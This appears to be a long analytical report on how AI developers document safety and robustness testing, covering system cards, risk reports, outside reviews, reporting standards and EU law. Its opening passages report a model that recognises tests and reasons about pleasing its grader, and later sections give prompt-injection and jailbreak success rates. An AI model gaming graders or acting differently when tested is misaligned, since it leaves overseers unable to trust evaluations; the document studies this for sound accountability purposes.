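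Anthropic partly concedes a weakness in the card's verdict on alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended. In the summary, it mentions "concerning hints" that the model recognises tests and thinks about how its answers will be graded, with only modest effects on behaviour. The model's written reasoning included speculation about pleasing a grader in about 0.1% of training episodes, but its internal activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of the episodes Anthropic sampled.

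These two figures measure different things, since the 5% includes harmless awareness. A closer comparison is with the roughly 0.5% of episodes in which the model seemed to use its awareness to get a better grade, though even that figure includes some cases that Anthropic considers benign. Still, the comparison suggests that reading the model's reasoning misses some of what the verdict depends on. Opus 4.7 also did much of the screening and scoring for its successor, and two models from the same family may miss the same problems. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs tested the model independently, on a smaller scale.

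None of this shows that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's independent reading of the card, found everyday safety as good as or better than in Opus 4.7 in all the main respects. Mowshowitz too noticed "some backsliding" on prompt injection and computer use, and thought this was probably because Anthropic had removed some adversarial training that encouraged dishonesty. If so, Anthropic may have made a reasonable tradeoff, but buyers can't judge it unless the summary describes it.

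Anthropic's nearest thing to an answer is its next model, Opus 5, released in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that the rate of success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is a real improvement, but the headline overstates the result. If the scenarios are independent, zero successes in 129 is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, and those scenarios tested agents operating a browser, not a whole computer.

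### Mistaking the model for the product

The Opus 4.8 card describes a product that is safer than the model inside it. Anthropic sent the model single messages about disordered eating that could lead to a harmful answer. Through the API, which other companies use to connect to the model, and without any instructions from Anthropic, 97.99% of the answers were harmless. In Anthropic's own app, which adds such instructions, 99.80% were harmless.

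Without the instructions, 2.01% of the answers were not harmless, ten times the 0.20% with them. That difference is easy to miss when the report gives only the percentage of harmless answers, because both figures look excellent and nearly equal. A company that builds a diet coach on the API and quotes the app's figure to its customers would overstate the safety of its product. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards. It reports that Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better in the app than through the API.

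A reader of the same card could also make the opposite mistake, by taking the result of a capability test as the behaviour of the product. Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the criteria for success in a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting. But Anthropic ran that test on a "helpful-only" version, with reduced safety training, to measure what the model is able to do. The version that customers use refused almost from the first message.

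Sometimes even the developer doesn't know which configuration is running. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers that check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its next risk report, in August.

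*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is that shares its title with the document it discusses, notes that the company also revised its earlier rating for the worse. A reader in February could not have found the error. Testing the classifiers harder would not have revealed it either, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on. Someone would have had to check which conversations passed through them.

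### Results without a reason

A report can give accurate results without explaining why they should reassure anyone. The best-documented examples concern dangerous capabilities and automated research, not robustness, but the step from result to conclusion is the same.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It based this on four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as close to saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put the model just below the danger threshold rather than above it, or what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic wrote that Claude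 Opus 4 did generally better than an earlier model on three simulated computer networks. The earlier model had already broken into two of the three, so a reader would want to know whether Opus 4 had broken into all of them.

One reasonable defence of the high thresholds these companies seem to use is that test questions are short and tidy, while making a weapon takes months of work with many setbacks. A model might therefore beat experts on the questions and still be of little practical use. But a developer who relies on this argument should state it and give some evidence for it, because the scores alone don't support it.

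A low score also needs an explanation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a better method might get more out of the same model. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on automated AI research to allow for several attempts, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.72. A committee that saw only the lower figure would not have known that a much higher one was possible.

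METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most thorough outside check of such reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could automate research so well that progress gets out of control. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The review describes what was wrong with that survey.

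- The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have believed that the chance was 40%, and the result would have looked the same.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, but not the ones whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations.
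- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's title and wording told employees that its purpose was to help rule the capability in or out, and one heading spoke of capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR also objected that AI might speed research up dangerously while people still choose its direction. Anthropic's wording was also stronger in the executive summary than in the section METR reviewed. In that section, Anthropic claimed that the model was "not at (or very close to)" full automation, while in the summary it claimed that the model was "far from" it.

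METR still agreed with the conclusion. It considered the risk from Opus 4.6 very low, mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. So the rating was probably right, but a reader who had only Anthropic's report could not have known that. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different danger from the same model, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Mowshowitz notes that in October METR again questioned the method of a risk report while accepting that the risk was low.

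Applying the May verdict to later models would be a mistake. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR had found that the argument left out this possibility.

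### How readers interpret the numbers

There seem to be few experiments on how buyers, managers or officials understand system cards, and it is not known how often they make the mistakes described here. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) came fairly close to such an experiment in *Interactive Model Cards*, where they asked 30 people, both experts and analysts without machine learning training, to think aloud while using different versions of a model's documentation. The interviews helped improve the design of the documents but did not measure how many readers drew a false conclusion.

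*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports randomised experiments in which participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers varied both the model's claimed accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. People followed the model more when the claimed accuracy was higher, but the effect depended on how well they then saw it perform. Participants could see the model's mistakes at once, whereas a release committee seldom gets such feedback on rare failures before it has to decide.

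Experts misread percentages too. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if it affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. A buyer who reads that a prompt-injection filter wrongly flags only 5% of harmless messages may likewise assume that most flagged messages are attacks, even though most will be harmless if attacks are rare.

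Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve this. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) examines how the public understands the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses for probabilities, each of which has a numerical definition. Readers consistently took the phrases to mean something less extreme than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied widely. Adding the numbers to the text helped. Anthropic's ratings have no numerical definitions, so when it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, readers could tell that the risk had gone up, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

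### Why developers leave things out

Some omissions protect the public, because a full list of the jailbreaks that worked would help future attackers, as would an account of which steps in making a weapon a model explains best. Omissions can also protect commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was speeding up the research were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

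Reports also take a lot of work, and much of it is voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's long reports and model cards among the things it has done for safety at a cost to its business. Anthropic's policy requires it to analyse a new model's risks only if the model is significantly more capable than those already covered, but the company sometimes publishes an analysis even when the policy doesn't require one.

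Openness also attracts criticism. Nearly every fault described above is known because a developer published the table, survey result or admission that revealed it. Meta said in 2025 that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results, so critics had no results to examine. Judging developers by the number of known faults in their reports would reward those who publish least.

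These reasons don't excuse all the faults, however. Counting a missing answer as a "no" doesn't protect a secret. Neither does leaving a decline in computer use out of a summary, and Anthropic could have mentioned that decline in one sentence.

When details must stay confidential, a developer can let outsiders see them and publish their own verdict, but the terms matter a great deal. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with the right to publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. In the November report, which came from a separate, earlier arrangement, METR says that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had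 most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so a regulator who reads the public version has to trust METR about findings the regulator can't see.

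## What a test report should record

Suppose the developer with the clean result writes "passed 520 of 520 safety tests" on its product page. A buyer can't tell which version the developer tested, whether a filter was on, what kinds of harm the requests involved or who decided that the answers were safe. The wording also makes one test with 520 requests sound like 520 different tests. The tester knew nearly all of the missing details at the time, and they fit on a single page.

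### Eleven fields

A test report should first state the claim the test is meant to support, because readers need it to judge whether the rest of the report supports it. A test with 520 prompts could support "the model rarely gives a harmful answer to a plain request in English", but not "the model is safe". Ordinary scores need the same precision. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. It traces the score to the model's accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as published in a collection by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another model's score on a different part of MATH would not be comparable with the 0.994, because it would come from different problems.

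A test report should record the model's version and safeguards so that a buyer doesn't credit the model alone with a result that depended on a filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state whether the tested version is the one that customers get. If it isn't, full marks also require an estimate of how much the two differ. The report should also name the company that hosts the model. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model may have different capabilities on different hosts, for example because one of them has compressed it.

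Listing the conditions the test covered and didn't cover shows how widely the result applies, and a sample question makes those conditions much easier to understand. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of an example and still show how hard the question is. This field should also state whether the model said it was being tested.

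A test report should state the threat model, which describes the assumed attacker's skills, resources and goal. Without it, readers may assume that a model that refuses a curious teenager will also refuse a determined criminal. In an invented sample entry, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The report should also state the attempt budget, which is how much effort the testers spent attacking the model. Another of their invented entries lists 47 jailbreak techniques and 240 hours of work over six weeks. Readers who know the budget won't mistake a success rate within 15 attempts for the rate of a single attempt.

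The report should give the judge's exact version and its measured error, since a judge that misses harmful answers makes any model look safer. This error is hard to measure when a run contains no known harmful answers on which to check the judge. The tester then has to take some from elsewhere, such as an older model, and say so in the report, because a judge may make different mistakes with different models. People should also read some of the answers. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights group, tested how language models recommend houses to buyers. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), manual checks found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a company may withdraw the model used as the judge, after which nobody can repeat the test.

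A test report should record aggregation, meaning how the tester turned answers into a score. This can affect whether one model appears better than another. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when asked to pick one correct answer per question. The test's designers later recommended a harder version in which a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% on it and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. The report should also give an uncertainty interval and the number of runs, so that readers don't assume a small difference between two models is real.

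Failures found and fixed are easy to leave out, because the final result looks better without them. As a rule of thumb, the International Network advises testers who adjust prompts or settings to do so on 70% to 80% of the questions and report results only for the rest. The same principle applies to a developer who repairs the model between runs. However, the split makes rare failures harder to rule out. It would leave 104 to 156 of the 520 prompts for the final test, and a run with no failures on 104 prompts can rule out only failure rates above about 2.8%. Writing new prompts after the repair would be better.

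A developer should set the threshold before the test, since almost any score can be made to look acceptable afterwards. It is possible to calculate in advance how strict a threshold is. If the rule allows at most one harmful answer in n independent requests, a model with failure rate p meets it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 requests, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 3.4% chance of meeting the rule, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 90% chance. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the worse model's chance rises to 8%.

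The last field should record what result would have changed the release decision. The tests were a reason for the release only if some result could have stopped it. A release usually depends on several tests, so a threshold for each one isn't enough, and readers also need to know how the developer would have combined the results. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic published a threshold for each of its tests on Claude Opus 4 without stating which combination of results would have led to a different verdict.

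### The 520 prompts as a full entry

Here is what the developer's notes might contain once someone writes them up properly. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In our app, the model rarely gives a harmful answer to a plain harmful request in English. We make no claim about deliberate attacks. |
| Version and safeguards | Version 4.2, which we plan to release, with our standard instructions and the output filter on. We did not test it without the filter. |
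| Conditions | 520 single requests from AdvBench, a public list, in eight risk categories. They cover 8 of the 960 combinations on our list. We did not test other languages, longer conversations, tools, memory, images or speech, or check whether the model recognised the test. |
| Threat model | A member of the public with no special skills who types a harmful request in plain words. |
| Attempt budget | One answer per request, no jailbreaks. |
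| Judge | An automated judge, version 2.0. It flagged 160 of 200 harmful answers from an older model (80%). A person read 100 of the final 520 answers and found none harmful. |
| Aggregation | Share of requests that drew a harmful answer. All requests count equally, and we did not score severity. |
| Uncertainty | First run: 0.3% to 2.0% (95% interval). This makes no allowance for similar prompts or for answers the judge missed. Second run: no interval, because we had repaired the model using the same list. |
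| Failures found and fixed | First run, version 4.1: four harmful answers, all about self-harm. We trained the model to refuse those four requests. Second run, version 4.2: none. |
| Threshold | Set before the first run: at most one harmful answer to 520 requests that we have not used in training. Version 4.1 did not meet it. |
| What would change the decision | Release is on hold. We will lift the hold if version 4.2 gives at most one harmful answer to 520 new requests. |

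A manager or buyer who doesn't want to work through the table needs a short interpretation next to it:

> The model gave no harmful answer to 520 requests, but only after we had trained it on the four it got wrong the first time. This shows that the training worked for those four. Before that training, the model gave a harmful answer to about one request in 130, and we don't know how much better it does now on requests it hasn't seen. We have not tested whether someone could trick it, or how it behaves in long conversations or other languages. The model is not ready for release.

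The line on the product page was accurate, since version 4.2 did pass on all 520 requests. But the model had failed the developer's own release test, and no version has passed it yet.

### What the published schemes cover

The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a document that describes a model's properties and performance. It is the oldest reporting format still in wide use. According to McCaslin and colleagues, it is also the most widely adopted, but developers vary greatly in how much detail they include. Today's system cards are a type of model card.

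The US standards institute, NIST, has drafted two newer schemes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers automated tests of language models, and NIST took comments until 31 March. The International Network still cited the draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since. The second draft, AI 200-2, dates from August, with comments open until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals.

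| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Basic details of the model, test results, information about risks | Records of individual test runs, descriptions of the benchmarks |
| STREAM (2025), McCaslin and colleagues | 28 items, from the threat model to the interpretation of results | Red teaming, trials with human users, risks other than chemical and biological ones |
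| AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026), NIST | Choosing benchmarks, running them, analysing and reporting the results | Kinds of evaluation other than automated benchmarks |
| AI 200-2 (draft, August 2026), NIST | Designing a custom assessment of an AI system | A fixed set of tests, so two organisations' results may not be comparable |
| *Best Practice* (July 2026), International Network | Settings, safeguards, checks on the judge, aggregation, uncertainty, logs | Red-team testing, agents, the interpretation of results |

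STREAM comes closest to covering the eleven fields. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and it requires all the information to be in one document. Its items on interpretation include how much time staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. A disagreement like the one in Anthropic's employee survey would belong there. The standard was written for tests of dangerous capabilities, but most of it also applies to robustness tests, because in both cases a tester who doesn't try hard enough gets a reassuring result. STREAM has no item for failures that the developer found and fixed.

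*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by researchers at Princeton, describes the draft's three practices for analysis and reporting: quantifying uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. NIST covers the statistics separately in AI 800-3. The draft also mentions publishing transcripts as an emerging practice, which the researchers strongly support. In transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores did not show. They also want claims to depend on whether a person checks the work, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough only with that check. NFHA asks NIST to add recommendations on what an organisation should do when a test finds harm.

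The developer with the 520 prompts would get the least help from the July guide, although it is the most practical of these documents. The International Network wrote it for outside testers who run existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of refusal like the 520 prompts. Its advice on judges, settings and logs would still be useful. But it also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow all of it, measure the failure rate well, and have no guidance on whether that rate is low enough for release.

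### How far published reports comply

Reuel and colleagues carried out the largest audit. They combined several public databases into about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and checked which details came with each result. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

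Where outside testers and developers both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers recorded 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers recorded none. Such overlaps are rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Without the missing settings, nobody can work out why the scores differ.

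These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The researchers collected the details automatically from databases, so a setting that a developer mentions only on page 140 of a system card could count as missing.

Reed and colleagues avoided that problem by reading the reports themselves. They used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two analysts scored each test independently, and the companies were then sent the assessments for comment. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for some test, but a typical entry met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19.

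No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a description of what results would have overturned the conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. They also chose companies that already published more than most, so their results may make the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was.

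### From results to a decision

Even a complete record covers only one test, while a release committee has to decide about the whole product. A safety case connects test records to that decision. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms.

For the developer's chatbot, the top claim might be that the app is safe enough for English-speaking customers. That claim depends on at least four others:

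- People who make plain harmful requests rarely get harmful answers.
- People who try to get round the safeguards need more time or money than the answers are worth to them.
- The filter runs on every conversation.
- Staff will notice failures after release and can fix them quickly.

The 520 prompts are evidence for the first claim only, and after the repair they are weak evidence even for that. The second claim needs an attack with a stated budget, and the third needs a check of the logs. Anthropic's contractor conversations, which went unfiltered for almost a year, show why the developer can't assume the third claim is true. Writing the argument down makes it clear that three of its four claims have no evidence yet.

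A safety case also has to convert the failure rate into an expected number of harmful answers, which a committee can weigh. If customers send 10,000 plain harmful requests a month, the 0.77% failure rate from the first run would mean about 77 harmful answers a month, with an interval of about 30 to 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The committee might tolerate 77 rude jokes but not 77 answers that encourage self-harm. All four failures in the first run were about self-harm.

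Each step of such an argument depends on assumptions, which developers often leave unstated. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, and that outside experts review the defence. They name three assumptions behind any test of an existing model for dangerous capabilities. The first is that the testers have thought of all the ways the model could cause harm. The second is that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real tasks they stand for. The third is that the testers have got the model to show what it can do.

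For the 520 prompts, the first assumption is that the eight risk categories include every serious harm. The second is that a model that refuses these requests would also refuse them when other people word them differently. The third is that plain requests are enough to bring out harmful answers. The developer could defend the first with incident reports and expert advice, and could test the second with new prompts. The experiments with jailbreaks show that the third is false for many models, so the developer has to limit the claim to people who don't attack the model.

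Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that regulation could stop development of a high-risk system if its developer can't justify the assumptions. They believe some assumptions about misuse by people could be justified, but they see no current way to justify others, such as that testers have found everything a model could do when acting on its own, or that warning signs will appear well before a dangerous capability does. Taken literally, their rule would halt the development of any high-risk system whose case for safety depends on such tests. People who consider the risk extreme may want that. Others can accept the duty to declare assumptions but not the halt, because a regulator can at least see from a declared weak assumption where to ask for more evidence.

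### Secrecy, cost and box-ticking

A detailed record could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which presents the shared views of several large AI companies, mentions this risk and adds that dishonest developers could tune their models to a test whose design they know, and that published questions may end up in the training data of later models. The brief proposes publishing some of the prompts and keeping the rest hidden. Scale AI did something similar with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with NIST. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says the company withheld the data so that models could not have seen it before the test.

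McCaslin and colleagues recommend that only auditors see details that really are dangerous. The developer gives the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the published report that it has seen the material. Under STREAM, the details then count as published. Few of the eleven fields need this. An attacker could use a working jailbreak or the full text of a harmful answer, but would learn little from the number of requests, the date of a repair or the release threshold. The value of the auditor's access also depends a lot on how freely the auditor can publish, as with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

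The time it takes to fill in a report is a more serious problem for small firms. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms that testers must fill in by hand have never been widely used, so they fill their own cards automatically from existing records and accept incomplete ones. That saves work, but software can only collect what somebody wrote down. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their items. In the entry for the 520 prompts, the only field that takes much time is the judge's error. At three minutes per answer, labelling 200 answers takes one person ten hours, and the firm can reuse the labels until it changes the judge or the model changes a lot.

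Nobody seems to have established which fields a firm should drop if it lacks the resources to record them all, and the International Network says that what testers with few resources should prioritize is an open question. NFHA suggests stricter rules for uses such as housing, lending and healthcare. Those rules would not apply to a company whose chatbot recommends recipes.

The hardest objection to answer is that reporting can become box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether anyone reviewed the answer key independently. A developer can't satisfy the specific question with general assurances. But the researchers concede that a report can meet every criterion even if its tests are badly flawed. A developer who honestly records that the judge misses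 60% of harmful answers has reported what was required but still run a poor test. The record is still useful, because a buyer can see that the result means little. A high completeness score should therefore never count as a sign that the model is safe.

A developer can fill in every field of a report and still write something false. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Catching that kind of deception takes someone who can compare the report with the original data. The International Network advises testers to keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, along with the model version and settings. An auditor with the logs from the 520 prompts could have a second judge mark the answers, and would find the four failures in the first run even if the developer had not reported them.

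## What laws and technical standards require

Much of what developers report about robustness is voluntary, and so is NIST's guidance on reporting it. The EU and some American states have begun to require parts of this reporting. Under each rule, a developer needs to know whether it must test robustness, whether it must document and explain its metrics, and how much testing is enough.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Start date |
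|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Providers of systems that could make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 |
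| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Providers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The most detailed testing rules in the European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) cover high-risk systems. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system, so these rules would not apply to the developer with the 520 prompts. They would apply if the developer adapted the model to rank job applications for employers.

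The Act's main rule is in *Article 15* (European Commission online edition), which requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers resistance to attackers, including adversarial examples. For the job-application tool, an unusual page layout would be a robustness problem, while hidden text telling the model to rank an applicant first would be a cybersecurity problem. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance.

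Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its purpose. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, but they must do so before they see the results.

Suppose one developer decides to allow layout changes to alter the ranking of at most 2% of applications. It tests 520 reformatted applications and finds no changes in ranking, which gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A competitor allows 10% and stops after 29 tests without a change, for an upper bound of 9.8%. Both have met the thresholds they set in advance. The competitor initially decides for itself whether 10% is "appropriate", because for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, developers assess their own compliance before they sell the system. An authority can challenge that decision later.

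The employer who buys the tool and the authority that supervises its use receive different documents. Article 13 requires the employer's instructions to state the level of robustness the developer has tested and the employer can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level, such as badly scanned applications. The instructions must name the metrics for accuracy, but the article's wording is unclear on whether they must also name the metrics for robustness.

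The authority can see much more. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which under *Annex IV* must include the robustness metrics, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A developer who repaired a model after a failed first run would therefore have to file the report of that run as well as the later one. The developer also has to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. The list doesn't explicitly mention the judge's error rate or the number of attempts at each attack. A buyer has no general right to see these documents.

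### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets smaller companies fill in a simplified form for the technical documentation. The amendment took effect six days before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

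Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers may keep selling new copies of them. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without having to comply with Article 15. A major redesign to make the tool more robust would end the exemption, which gives its developer a reason to avoid one.

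The amendment also added a ban that works partly as a robustness rule. From 2 December 2026, nobody may put a system on the market without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if it foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amendment's explanatory part describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They have to account for users who foreseeably try to get round them without significant technical modification.

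That is a rough threat model. The safeguards should hold against someone who rewords a request, but they probably don't have to hold against someone who retrains the model. The amendment doesn't specify how often the safeguards may fail.

### The missing robustness standard

Terms such as "appropriate level" are common in EU product law. The technical detail usually comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that once the Commission has assessed a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to that standard meets the requirements it covers. Developers may use other methods, but Annex IV then requires them to describe those methods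 in detail.

The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act, including one on robustness, in May 2023. A draft, prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness", later went out for comment. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

By July, prEN 18229-2 had become the number of a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The overview has no separate entry for robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists a new project on robustness, Part 5, which began on 4 August. DIN gives the same starting date for Part 4, a new project on accuracy.

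The robustness standard therefore got a new project less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties start. The committee may be able to reuse much of the earlier draft, but the new part still needs drafting, approval and the Commission's assessment. The amended Act fixes the dates, so the duties will start even if the standard is late.

Until the standards are ready, companies looking for guidance can easily be confused. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding interim guide to robustness that refers readers to prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now describes that draft as a document about transparency. DIN's page for the draft still shows the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency.

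Another draft, prEN 18282, deals with attacks. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, among other things, and includes "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. A developer who wants to address both accidental faults and attacks will therefore need two standards.

Even a finished robustness standard may not set a pass mark. The JRC thinks it may be impossible to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. Instead, it wants the standard to set requirements for how developers choose robustness measures and for the conditions under which they test, monitor and report. The job-application developer would still choose its 2% threshold, but would have to justify it using common criteria.

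### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on robustness. Its first part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview and sets no binding requirements. It describes a cycle in which the tester states the robustness goals, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and checks whether the system has met the goals. As part of the goals, the tester has to supply the metrics and the values that count as success.

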